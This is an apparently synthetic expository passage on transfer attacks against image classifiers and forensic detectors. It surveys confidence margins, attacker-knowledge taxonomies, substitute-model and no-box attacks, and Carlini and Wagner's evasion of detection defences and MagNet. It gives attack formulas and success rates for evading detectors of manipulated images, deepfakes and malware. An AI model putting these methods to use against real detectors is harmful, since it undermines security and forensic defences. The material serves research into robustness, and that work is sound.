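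They used a shallow network with three convolutional layers and a deeper one with nine. They trained on two collections of photographs, RAISE, taken with cameras, and VISION, taken with phones and tablets. The source and target could differ in their training data, their architecture, or both. Without an attack, every detector was at least 96 percent accurate.

The main attack was a version of I-FGSM that stops as soon as it fools the source and keeps the smallest successful perturbation it finds. Its smallest possible step was 0.001 of the pixel range in the weak setting and 0.01 in the strong setting. In both settings, the attack fooled the source on essentially every image. The table shows the percentage of examples that also fooled the target.

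| Source and target | Resizing, weak | Resizing, strong | Median filtering, weak | Median filtering, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different data, RAISE to VISION | 4.9 | 69.2 | 4 | 84.5 |
| Different data, VISION to RAISE | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7 | 94.2 |
| Different architecture | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18.1 | 82.5 |
| Both different | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 79.6 |

The two settings differ almost entirely in how far they overshoot the decision boundary. In the strong setting, the largest change to any pixel averaged 2.55 on the 0–255 scale, which is exactly one step of the smallest permitted size. In the weak setting it averaged about 0.26, again roughly one step. The weak setting's step was enough to fool the source model, and the strong setting went about ten times as far. Neither setting took many steps, so overfitting by a long iterative attack can't explain the weak setting's low transfer rates.

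Barni and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples against forensic detectors generally don't transfer, unlike those in ordinary image recognition, and that a defender could take advantage of this by limiting what attackers know. They also tried an attack that alters only a few pixels. Across both attacks, 26 of the 32 combinations they tested fooled the target on less than 19 percent of images. All six exceptions used the strong settings, and strong I-FGSM worked on nearly 80 percent of images or more in every test on median filtering. Their conclusion fits the resizing results and the weak attacks, but not the strong attack on median filtering. They noted that the strong attack left visible artefacts in smooth areas, and they called for more work on attack strength.

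The asymmetry in the resizing results is harder to explain. The strong attack succeeded 69.2 percent of the time from RAISE to VISION but 0.2 percent in the other direction, with perturbations of the same size. A difference in distance to the boundary along a shared direction is probably not enough to explain this. A step of about 0.26 along its own gradient fooled the RAISE detector, but a step ten times as large along the VISION detector's gradient did not, so the two gradients must point in quite different directions. Barni and colleagues suggest that the features a detector learns depend partly on its dataset.

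### Requiring a larger margin

Tondi and Barni, from the same group, helped write a reply to this conclusion, *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (Li, Tondi and colleagues, 2020). It pointed out that popular attack software minimises distortion and so leaves its examples close to the boundary. The researchers first tried letting an attack run until it had degraded the image by a set amount, but more distortion did not reliably produce a stronger attack. They then changed the stopping rule so that an attack finishes only once its example exceeds a required confidence margin, c, on the source. Setting c = 0 gives the usual rule. Any iterative attack can use the new rule, including Carlini and Wagner's, which in its standard form doesn't always reach the margin set for it.

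Li and colleagues measured the cost in image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the root-mean-square change per pixel on the 0–255 scale. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and each drop of 20 dB means a tenfold increase in r. A PSNR of 70 dB corresponds to an r of about 0.08, 50 dB to 0.8, and 30 dB to 8.

The table shows results for Carlini and Wagner's attack with no margin and with the largest margin tested. The shallow and deep networks have the same architectures as in the 2018 study, and VGG-16 is a standard image classifier retrained as a detector. The source and target were trained on the same photographs except where noted in the table.

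| Detectors | Success, c = 0 | PSNR | Success, largest c | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Median filtering** | | | | |
| VGG-16 to shallow | 8.4% | 69.1 dB | 91.2% | 48.1 dB |
| Shallow to deep | 0.2% | 72.0 dB | 83.6% | 45.2 dB |
| Shallow to deep, different data | 0.0% | 70.5 dB | 78.0% | 45.1 dB |
| **Resizing** | | | | |
| VGG-16 to shallow | 1.2% | 71.5 dB | 64.4% | 32.2 dB |
| Shallow to deep | 0.4% | 68.3 dB | 80.4% | 34.0 dB |
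| Shallow to deep, different data | 0.8% | 73.3 dB | 17.0% | 33.6 dB |

In the first pairing, r rose from about 0.09 to 1.0, and in the second from about 0.06 to 1.4. The increases are proportionally large, but the final perturbations are still small. The original ones were so small that saving the image with whole-number pixel values would mostly erase them. For resizing, the largest margins raised r to between 5.1 and 6.3, and success still varied widely between pairings.

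With no margin, the attacks that minimised distortion best transferred worst. From the shallow to the deep median-filtering detector, I-FGSM succeeded on 23.2 percent of images at 59.7 dB, while Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD each succeeded on 0.2 percent, at 72.0 and 74.5 dB. I-FGSM's cruder steps carried its examples further past the boundary. With a margin of c = 100, all three attacks succeeded on 83 to 86 percent of images, so the choice of attack mattered much less when each had to reach the same margin.

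Attacks that took more steps also transferred better. When Li and colleagues ran I-FGSM on the VGG-16 median-filtering detector, one or two steps were enough at a margin of c = 0, and larger margins took more. As the margin grew, success on the shallow detector rose from 27.2 to 96.4 percent. If overfitting through repeated steps had been the main problem, transfer should have fallen. Adding momentum made almost no difference, but the researchers kept only a fifth of the running total of gradients at each step, and the original momentum attack worked best when it kept all of it.

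### Where a larger margin stops helping

A large margin on the source doesn't guarantee any margin on the target. With the deep resizing detector as the source and the shallow one as the target, the success rate never rose much above 20 percent at an acceptable PSNR. Li and colleagues say this happens when the source's gradient almost vanishes, so the attacker has no useful direction in which to go further.

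An attack can also push an example too far to transfer. Carlini and Wagner's attack, transferred from the shallow resizing detector to the deep one, succeeded on 82.4 percent of images at c = 50, 85.2 percent at c = 80, and 80.4 percent at c = 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had crossed the target's boundary twice. In the one-dimensional picture, the target might be wrong only between 1.2 and 2.0, so an example at 2.1 would fool the source but not the target.

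Evidence from ordinary image classification gives less support for using larger margins. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 image classifiers, found that raising κ made Carlini and Wagner's attack transfer only slightly better, and still less well than I-FGSM. Raising κ also made the attack fail more often on the source model.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent adversarial images to four commercial services, run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. A larger logit margin often did not improve transfer. For one source model, raising the required margin from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to Amazon's service. The gap between the softmax probabilities of the top two classes predicted transfer much better.

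One reason is that logits have no fixed scale. If a network's final layer multiplies every logit by ten, its predictions stay the same but every margin becomes ten times as large. This is also why a margin of 13 was enough for one of Li and colleagues' sources while another needed 100. The softmax gap, by contrast, soon stops growing as the margin increases. With two classes, a logit margin of 1 gives a probability gap of 0.46, a margin of 5 gives 0.987, and any margin above 10 gives practically 1. The softmax gap can't predict transfer everywhere. Transfer from the shallow to the deep median-filtering detector succeeded 56.0 percent of the time at c = 50 and 83.6 percent at c = 100, although the softmax gap is effectively constant over that range. Where the gap does predict transfer, most of the benefit probably comes from the first few units of margin.

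Mao and colleagues also found that the L2 norm of a perturbation correlated above 0.8 with how often the services misclassified the image. They even tried changing every pixel at random by plus or minus 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), redrawing the changes until the source model made a mistake, and the services misclassified 16.5 to 39.1 percent of the resulting images. A larger margin might therefore work partly by making the perturbation larger.

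For the resizing detectors, the size of the perturbation did not alone determine whether an attack transferred. In the 2018 study, the strong attack from the shallow to the deep detector had a PSNR of 40.0 dB and succeeded on 0.2 percent of images. With c = 50, Carlini and Wagner's attack used a smaller perturbation, at 45.9 dB, and succeeded on 82.4 percent. The comparison is not exact, because Li and colleagues had trained their networks afresh, but the difference is large. The 2018 attack took one long step in the direction of the first gradient, while the later one kept recomputing its direction as it increased the margin. To transfer between these detectors, an attack had to go further past the decision boundary and also update its direction as it went.

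### Which claim a defender can rely on

"Adversarial examples do not transfer to this detector" can mean that the smallest change that fools the source does not fool the target, or that no example the attacker can build on the source within the distortion budget ε fools the target. The second claim implies the first whenever the smallest change fits the budget. But examples that fail to transfer at minimum distortion may transfer when the attacker uses more of the budget. Li and colleagues' deep median-filtering detector, for example, withstood 99.8 percent of the examples made with no margin but only 16.4 percent of those made with the largest.

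A defence can work against some transferred adversarial examples and fail against others. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) tested a defence called Target Training on examples made for an undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier was 74.8 percent accurate on DeepFool examples, compared with 84.3 percent on unaltered images. The defence did not stop PGD examples, or Carlini and Wagner examples with κ = 40, from transferring.

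A defender can't rely on the first claim, because the attacker chooses when to stop. The attacker can require a larger margin without knowing anything about the target, and reaching it takes only a few more steps. The larger margin adds distortion, but the images in the median-filtering tests still had an average PSNR above 40 dB. Demontis and colleagues followed this reasoning in their transfer experiments, making examples that the source model misclassified as confidently as the distortion limit allowed.

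*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. It traces the idea to research that used tiny changes to study how sensitive deep networks are, which is a different question from how secure they are. It also describes how testing with a weak attack can mislead a defender. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack evaded a detector of malicious PDF files only 0.025 percent of the time, and they credited the detector's nonlinearity. Other researchers then evaded nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient to the most confident mistake they could reach within a limit on changes. Šrndić and Laskov later showed that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

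*Wild Patterns* recommends plotting a model's error rate against the attacker's perturbation limit, using an attack that maximises confidence at each point. The curve shows how performance falls as the limit increases, while a test with minimum-distortion examples gives only an average level of perturbation.

Adversarial examples sometimes fail to transfer within a given perturbation budget. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images with PGD at ε = 16/255. For every source detector, the success rate was 7.5 percent or less against at least one of the other six. But the same images easily fooled some of the other detectors, so a low rate applies to a particular pair of models and is little evidence that the target is secure. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, with ε = 8/255, average success was 7.2 percent for a standard set of attacks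 and 19.5 percent for an attack with a confidence margin of 1. The second attack also had to work on slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of each image, so the margin may not explain the whole difference.

A defender therefore needs the second claim, but an experiment can support it only for the attacks and source models it includes. For example, with the largest margin and a PSNR of about 34 dB, Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled Li and colleagues' deep resizing detector on 17.0 percent of images when the source model was trained on different photographs from the detector. The rate was 80.4 percent when both were trained on the same photographs.

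## What an attacker without the model may still know

Both attackers in that last comparison were black-box attackers, since neither had the detector's parameters, but the one with the detector's training photographs succeeded almost five times as often. A black-box attacker's success rate therefore means little without a description of what the attacker knew.

### Five kinds of knowledge

An attacker may know the input features, which are the measurements the target model receives. For an image classifier, these are usually just the pixels. A malware detector may use undisclosed features, such as a reputation score, alongside features that anyone can compute from the program file. An attacker who doesn't know about a feature has to build a source model without it.

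The attacker may also have some or all of the training data, or know the learning algorithm and architecture. If an adversarial-input detector guards the classifier, the attacker may know that it exists and what type it is. The attacker may also be able to send inputs to the target and see its outputs, which can range from a single label to a score for every class. *SoK* reports that the best attack using only labels succeeded 20 percent of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks using all the scores almost always succeeded.

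Older lists of what an attacker may know differ slightly. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier and the answers to queries. *Wild Patterns* lists only the first four. Neither list includes a separate detector.

Researchers also use the term "limited-knowledge attacker" for different attackers. In *Wild Patterns*, this attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but lacks the training data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) also uses the term for an attacker who has the training data but doesn't know the algorithm. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the attacker collects data similar to the training data and, where possible, labels it with the target's answers.

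### Three ways to classify attackers

Carlini and Wagner classify attackers by what they know about an adversarial-input detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists and tries to fool only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector on a separate dataset of similar size and quality. The names can mislead, because all three attackers have the classifier's parameters when the classifier and the detector are separate models.

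*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers along four dimensions: the features they can read, the algorithm they use for the source model, the training instances they have, and the features they can change, called leverage. Leverage is an ability rather than knowledge, but it limits the attack in the same way.

*SoK* surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers. It covers whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the answers are, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a good model. It also accounts for pretrained networks, since an attacker who downloads one trained on ImageNet gets much of the benefit of ImageNet without having the images.

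| | Carlini and Wagner | FAIL | *SoK* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | Not a category | Which ones the attacker can read | Only as part of how similar the data is |
| Training data | Similar but separate data for the limited-knowledge attacker | Which examples the attacker has | How similar the data is, and whether there is enough |
| Algorithm and architecture | Known | May differ from the target's | Not a category |
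| Detector | The main category | Not a category | Not a category |
| Answers to queries | Not a category | Only a limit on their number | Whether the attacker gets any, and how detailed they are |

Suciu and colleagues also measured how each gap in knowledge affects an attacker's results. They used JSMA to attack a small convolutional network trained on 50,000 MNIST images. JSMA is a targeted attack that changes the most influential pixels one after another until the source model outputs the chosen class. Each row of the next table shows the result of 100 attacks, or of two sets of 100 where it gives a range.

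| What the attacker lacks | Fooled the source | Fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% |
| The architecture (source has one hidden layer fewer) | 99% | 10% |
| The architecture (source has half the units in its fully connected layers) | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| 20% of the training images, but has new ones from the same source | 90–96% | 18–19% |

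Suciu and colleagues conclude that success falls sharply when the attacker has fewer of the target's training images. The table is weak evidence for this, because the white-box attacker also has the target model. No row covers an attacker who has all 50,000 images and trains a separate network with the target's architecture. The two attackers who had all the images but used a smaller network succeeded only 10 and 20 percent of the time. In the last row, one attacker had as many images as the target's owner but succeeded only 19 percent of the time. Much of the fall from 80 percent may therefore come from using a separately trained model, especially since JSMA stops as soon as it fools the attacker's own model.

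Hiding pixels from the attacker reduced the attack's success more than removing training images did. Letting the attacker change only part of the image could reduce success just as much. When the attacker had the target model but could change only 18 percent of the image, success fell to 4 percent. It was 34 percent when the attacker could change 41 percent of the image, and returned to 80 percent when they could change 62 percent.

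### A public dataset inside a private one

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 100,000 images, 60,000 of them from a public dataset. An attacker knows this and downloads the public images, but has never seen the other 40,000. This situation is realistic, and all three schemes have trouble with it.

Carlini and Wagner's scheme has no category for an attacker who knows only part of the training data. Their limited-knowledge attacker has a separate dataset of similar quality, while this attacker has many of the exact training images but may have nothing similar to the rest. If a detector protects the classifier, this attacker counts as limited-knowledge if they know about the detector and zero-knowledge if they don't, regardless of how much of the training data they have.

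FAIL can describe the attacker as having 60 percent of the training instances, but this figure doesn't measure how much the other 40 percent differ from them. In the MNIST experiment, the missing images were handwritten digits from the same collection as the rest. If the company took its private images with its own cameras, the public 60 percent may help an attacker much less.

*SoK* has a category meant for this case, called partial overlap, but the category is based on the distributions the images come from, not the images themselves. If the private images resemble the public ones, the attacker has complete overlap, and otherwise only partial. The attacker can't tell which without seeing the private images. *SoK* found no attack designed for someone with plenty of partly overlapping data, although it considers this perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

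A useful description of this attacker therefore has to state what share of the training examples they have, which FAIL covers, and how closely the remaining examples resemble the ones they have, which *SoK* covers.

### The exact training examples

"Knowing the dataset" can mean anything from having every training example to having a few similar pictures. Most transfer experiments assume the attacker has every example, because researchers use source and target networks trained on the same public dataset. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this assumption has probably made estimates of transfer too optimistic.

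*Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a typical result for such an attacker. The source model was a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet's training images, and the targets were seven other ImageNet networks, which averaged 67.0 percent accuracy on unaltered test images. PGD examples reduced this average to 14.3 percent, and PGD with random resizing reduced it to 9.7 percent. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale, considerably larger than the usual 16.

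Having the exact training data doesn't guarantee success. Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks were trained on the same data, yet their targeted adversarial examples produced the chosen class on another network at most 4 percent of the time.

### Other images from the same source

An attacker who has different data from the same source can do nearly as well as one who has the target's training data, at least on an easy dataset. When built with a large confidence margin, almost all of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples transferred between MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data. But the attacker in that test had as many images as the target's owner.

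Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, studied an attacker who has at most 20 images from two classes and can neither access the target's training data nor query the target. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them. When Li, Guo and Chen used such classifiers to generate adversarial examples, eight ImageNet targets classified 81.3 percent of the examples correctly.

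They did better with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and build an image from the compressed version. They trained each autoencoder to turn every picture of one class into the same sample picture from that class, so it had to learn what distinguishes the two classes. The attack then altered images to move the autoencoder's output away from the correct sample and towards those of the other class. With ε = 0.1, this reduced the targets' average accuracy to 31.3 percent. Examples made on a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images reduced it only to 36.3 percent.

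The comparison probably favors the autoencoders, because the attack on them ended with 100 steps of a method that strengthens changes to a network's intermediate features, while the attack on the ResNet-50 appears to have used only plain I-FGSM. The attacker also has to train a new source model for every small group of images.

Li, Guo and Chen also attacked Clarifai's commercial system for recognising celebrities, using source models trained on ten face images each. The system's accuracy fell from 100 to 15.4 percent, compared with 14.3 percent when the source was a face-recognition network trained on millions of images. With a smaller limit on changes to each image (ε = 0.08), accuracy fell to 33.7 percent with the ten-image models and 21.9 percent with the network, so the large training set helped more when the attacker could change the images less.

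Sun and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers can also work as sources if the attacker uses only their first layers. These layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which a network can learn from few images. They trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 images from outside ImageNet's training set. When they used PGD on the whole network, the targets' average accuracy was 50.3 percent. When they instead altered each image so that its first-layer features resembled those of an image from another class, average accuracy was 26.7 percent.

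A further change reduced it to 17.4 percent. Suppose the source's first layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights w, and the target's first layer has the weights w + wA for some matrix A. Then

(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax)

so the difference in weights has the same effect as adding Ax to the input. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for perturbations that still worked after the most harmful small change to the input, in the hope that they would also work on a target with slightly different weights. The next table shows how the targets' average accuracy depended on the number of training images for the source.

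| Images | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 39.4% | 29.9% | 25.4% | 23.2% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 15.8% | 14.2% |

With 10,000 images, the attack did as well as ordinary PGD on a source model trained on the full training set, but worse than PGD with random resizing. The labels made little difference. With 1,000 unlabelled images, accuracy was 18.1 percent.

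Sun and colleagues also report that their attack beats the autoencoders, but this comparison isn't reliable. Their autoencoder figures are almost identical to those that Li, Guo and Chen published for different test images. SENet, one of the target models, classified 87 percent of the weakest adversarial examples correctly in the earlier test, but only 51 percent of unaltered images in the later one.

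These results show that an attacker needs surprisingly little data to cause some error in an ordinary classifier. But they all come from untargeted attacks that allowed large perturbations, so they give little idea of what an attacker with 20 images could do when limited to small perturbations or when aiming for a particular class.

### Data from elsewhere

An attacker may know the task but have to collect the data independently. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) simulated this with pictures from Bing and Google. They trained 72 networks on three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and ran about 13,000 tests. The attacker's model and the target could differ in where their data came from, their architecture, and the proportions of the two classes.

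Attacks almost failed to transfer between networks with the same data and different architectures. They transferred better between networks with the same architecture and different data, but those networks probably also started from the same pretrained parameters, so the architecture may not fully explain the difference.

An attacker may also not know the class proportions in the target's training data. When the target was trained on four times as many images of one class as of the other, it was easy to make an image of the rarer class pass as the common one and very hard to do the reverse. This favours attackers in security, where the malicious class is often the rarer one. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to deepfake detectors but keeps the classes balanced, which leaves four cases, in which the attacker's data and architecture each either match the target's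 or differ.

Sun and colleagues tried a source network trained on STL-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles, together with two ImageNet test images. The average accuracy of the ImageNet targets fell to 16.0 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems because STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet.

Inkawhich and colleagues went further and used source and target models with no classes in common. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "bird" and "big cat", and trained the source models on 15 of these and the targets on the other 15. The source had no output for the class the attacker wanted, so the attacker had to aim for one of the source's own classes instead. To choose it, the researchers sent unaltered images of the source's classes to the target and recorded its labels. If the target often labelled small vehicles as large vehicles,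 for example, an attacker could aim for "small vehicle" on the source and hope that the target would output "large vehicle".

Both attacks used ten steps and the usual ε of 16/255. Altering the source's intermediate features produced "large vehicle" 65.3 percent of the time on average across six targets, compared with 6.2 percent for a momentum attack on the source's output. The feature attack had targeted success above 25 percent for seven of the eleven pairs of classes tested. A strong match between the classes did not guarantee success, since using "boat" as the stand-in for "large vehicle" worked only 2.1 percent of the time. In a harder split, with all the dogs on one side and all the cats and vehicles on the other, the best pair reached 44.8 percent.

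In both splits, the source's and target's images came from ImageNet. A third test used ImageNet sources against targets trained on Places365, a separate collection of scenes. Targeted success averaged about 26 percent across twelve pairs without a shared class, with a range of 6.6 to 59.5 percent, and about 44 percent across eight pairs with a shared class. For every pair, the targets misclassified at least 75 percent of the examples. Shared classes therefore help a targeted attack but are not essential. This attacker needed some of the target's labels to choose the stand-ins, although Inkawhich and colleagues note that many matches were easy to guess.

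### Only the target's labels

An attacker with almost no data can use the target's answers to make up for it, as Papernot and colleagues did against MetaMind's network. Their synthetic images grew out of either 150 MNIST test images or 100 digits that they had written on a laptop's trackpad. In each round, they retrained the source model on the target's labels and then made a new image from each old one:

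x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

where F_y is the source model's output for the label y that the target gave, and λ = 0.1. The formula moves each image in a direction in which the source's output changes quickly, so the target's next answers show where the source needs correcting. Random noise images did not work, probably because they look nothing like digits. Each round doubled the number of images, so six rounds turned 100 into 6,400.

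The resulting source models were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 81.2 percent when they started from MNIST images and 67.0 percent when they started from handwritten ones. Yet their FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's network 84.2 and 78.7 percent of the time, respectively. The attacker who started from handwritten images had no MNIST images, and so none of the target's training data. Suciu and colleagues suggest that choosing the new images in this way made the source a closer copy of the target, which would explain why their own attackers did so much worse with far more of the real data. But the FGSM attack also differed from theirs in using a large perturbation budget and counting any wrong class as a success.

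Papernot and colleagues got similar results on traffic signs. Starting from 500 or 1,000 images, they made adversarial examples with ε = 0.3, and 64 to 69 percent of these fooled a network they had trained themselves. Examples made with the least accurate of their three source models transferred at least as well as the others. According to *SoK*, however, training a source model on the target's answers in this way fails for complex image classification, and one newer method needs no initial data but uses at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model.

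## When the training data is enough to evade a detector

An attacker who can't query a detector may still be able to train a copy of it and attack the copy instead. In several published experiments, this fooled the original detector almost every time. The argument for expecting it to work has three steps:

1. The training data and the training recipe (the architecture, the learning algorithm and their settings) largely determine how a detector behaves, so an attacker with similar data and the same recipe can train a close copy.
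2. A close copy has much the same blind spots as the original, meaning that both wrongly accept many of the same altered inputs.
3. An altered input that evades the copy by a wide margin therefore evades the original too, even if their decision boundaries differ slightly.

Each step of this argument can fail. Two models with the same training data can misclassify different inputs, as the linear and quadratic models did in the XOR case. Evading the copy by a wide margin also doesn't help if the original's boundary lies in another direction. The argument therefore has to be tested on each detector.

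### Splitting the training data between attacker and defender

Carlini and Wagner tested the argument in their 2017 study of ten ways to detect adversarial examples. For their limited-knowledge attacker, they split a training set in half and trained one model on each half with the same procedure. The attacker had all the parameters of one model, and the defender used the other. Carlini and Wagner ran their minimum-distortion attack on the attacker's model, aiming for a chosen wrong class, and checked whether the resulting examples also worked on the defender's model.

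They considered this test informative only for a detector that stops attackers who don't know about it but fails against white-box attackers. An attacker who can evade the detector without knowing about it doesn't need a copy, and one who fails even with the detector's parameters would also fail without them.

The table gives their results on MNIST. For the density detector, they gave the attacker 5 percent of the training data instead of half.

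| Detector | What the attacker had to copy | Success on the defender's model | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | Classifier and detector, which are one network | 98% | 5.3, compared with 5.1 without a detector |
| Inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | Detector only | 84%, or 98% with a larger margin | 28% more with the larger margin |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | The stored training images | Succeeded, no rate given | 3.81, the same as for a white-box attacker |
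| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | The network | 90%, or 98% with a larger change | 3.68, or 4.23 for the larger change |

Grosse and colleagues' design adds an eleventh class to the ten digits. The defender trains an ordinary network, makes adversarial examples for it, labels them all as the extra class, and trains a new network on the digits and the adversarial examples together. Carlini and Wagner's version flagged 98.5 percent of the examples made by an attacker who didn't know about the defense. It made almost no difference against an attacker with a copy, whose attack succeeded as often as it did between two ordinary networks and needed only 4 percent more distortion. Gong and colleagues' separate detector gave the same results.

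A white-box attacker could fool an ordinary network with an average change of 2.05. An attacker without the parameters had to transfer the attack, which required a change about two and a half times as large, with or without a detector. Carlini and Wagner say that people can begin to notice a change of 3.81 on MNIST, which suggests that many of the images with a change of 5.3 looked odd. The experiment is strong evidence that this detector adds little protection to an ordinary network, but weaker evidence that an attacker could evade it without anyone noticing.

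Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input. In this test, the attacker knew the classifier and had to copy only the detector. Most examples that only just evaded the copy also evaded the real detector, and nearly all did when they evaded the copy by a larger margin. These results support the third step of the argument.

However, Metzen and colleagues designed the detector for CIFAR-10 and claimed nothing about MNIST. Carlini and Wagner also found the detector very hard to train, and its results depended heavily on the optimiser, the settings and the starting parameters. An attacker who had to guess these might train a much worse copy of the detector.

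### A detector made of its training data

The density detector is the clearest case of training data determining what a detector does. It checks whether an input resembles the training images that share its predicted class. If the classifier gives x the label t, the score is

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all s in Xₜ

where Xₜ is the set of training images with label t, h is the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The detector flags x if the score is below a threshold.

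Keeping the training images secret offers little protection here because the score is an average, and averages over two random samples of the same data are usually close. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so an attacker with 5 percent of them has about 300. The standard error of an average over 300 images is about 6 percent of the standard deviation of the individual terms. The attacker also knew the classifier, and therefore h, and lacked only the images. Carlini and Wagner had reason to expect this result because their white-box attack had used a random sample of only 100 training images.

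### A detector that relies on randomness

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units each time it runs. The dropout detector runs the network many times on the same input (30 in this test) and flags the input if the answers vary too much. It measures their variation as

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖₂² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖₂²

where F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r. If every run gives the same answer, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of one class and the other half of another, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The threshold in one MNIST test was 0.02.

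Carlini and Wagner had the parameters, but the detector still caught 60 percent of their first examples. They then fixed several random dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and searched for a change to the input that made all of these networks output the chosen class. This succeeded 98 percent of the time.

The attack also worked well on a network trained on different data, where reaching 98 percent success took only 15 percent more distortion. It probably transferred because it already had to work for dropout patterns that the attacker hadn't seen. It is in effect an attack on an ensemble of source models, which usually improves transfer. Carlini and Wagner consider this result a success for the defence, because the defence made a white-box attack nearly as hard as one that has to transfer.

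### From MNIST to CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner warn against judging a detector on MNIST alone. On CIFAR-10, most of these designs failed even against an attacker who was unaware of them. Metzen and colleagues' detector flagged 81 percent of adversarial examples there, but also 28 percent of natural images. The density detector scored 80 percent of adversarial examples as more normal than the original images.

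The dropout detector was the exception, catching 95 percent of the examples made by an attacker unaware of it. A white-box attacker could still evade it, but the average L2 change rose about fivefold to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner attribute this increase to the extra distortion needed for transfer, since on CIFAR-10 an example that transfers needs about four times as much distortion as one that does not. They call it the only defence in the study that they had not completely broken.

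Even so, a change of 1.1 is small. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, it changes each one by about 5 on the 0–255 scale, and Carlini and Wagner could not see it. They give no success rate on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who has only a copy of this detector, so the evidence that similar data is enough to evade it comes from images of digits.

These tests also favoured the attacker because the same people trained both models. Seven of the ten defences had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them from the published descriptions and trained the attacker's and defender's models with exactly the same procedure. An outsider working from those descriptions might have chosen different settings from the real defender.

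### Copying MagNet

MagNet, a defence that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, combines detection with repair. It uses autoencoders trained to reproduce ordinary images. If an image differs too much from its reconstruction, MagNet rejects it. Otherwise, MagNet gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original, which removes many small perturbations. The defender trains several autoencoders for this repair and picks one at random, so an attacker can't know which one is in use.

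*MagNet* (2017) reports that its defence either flagged or correctly classified more than 99 percent of examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack at every confidence margin tested. But these examples were built to fool the classifier without accounting for MagNet.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, took account of it by making copies. Their attacker knew the classifier and how MagNet worked, but not its trained autoencoders, and so trained 32 others. The attack then solved

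minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · C(x′) + d · D(x′)

C(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

D(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Here Rⱼ(x′), Dⱼ(x′) and τⱼ are copy j's reconstruction, detection score and threshold. C reaches its minimum once the classifier classifies every reconstruction as the chosen class t with a margin of at least κ. D is zero only if none of the copies flags the image. A binary search sets c and d.

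The attacker left room for error by using a confidence margin of κ = 1 and by making the copies stricter than the original. The copies' thresholds rejected 1 percent of natural images, while the original's rejected only 0.1 percent. Suppose a copy rejects scores above 0.8 and the original rejects scores above 1.0. An image that scores 0.8 on the copy then still passes the original if its score there is up to 0.2 higher.

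The attack succeeded on 99 percent of MNIST images, with an average L2 change of 2.25, compared with 1.64 without MagNet. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on every image, with a change of 0.45, compared with 0.30 without MagNet. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.45 alters each pixel value by only about 2 on the 0–255 scale. The change could stay this small partly because the attacker knew the classifier, so the example had to transfer only between autoencoders trained for the same simple task.

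This is better evidence than the MNIST results that copies can work on harder images, but the attacker again had the defender's exact recipe. The paper also doesn't mention separate training data, so the attacker may have used the same images as the defender.

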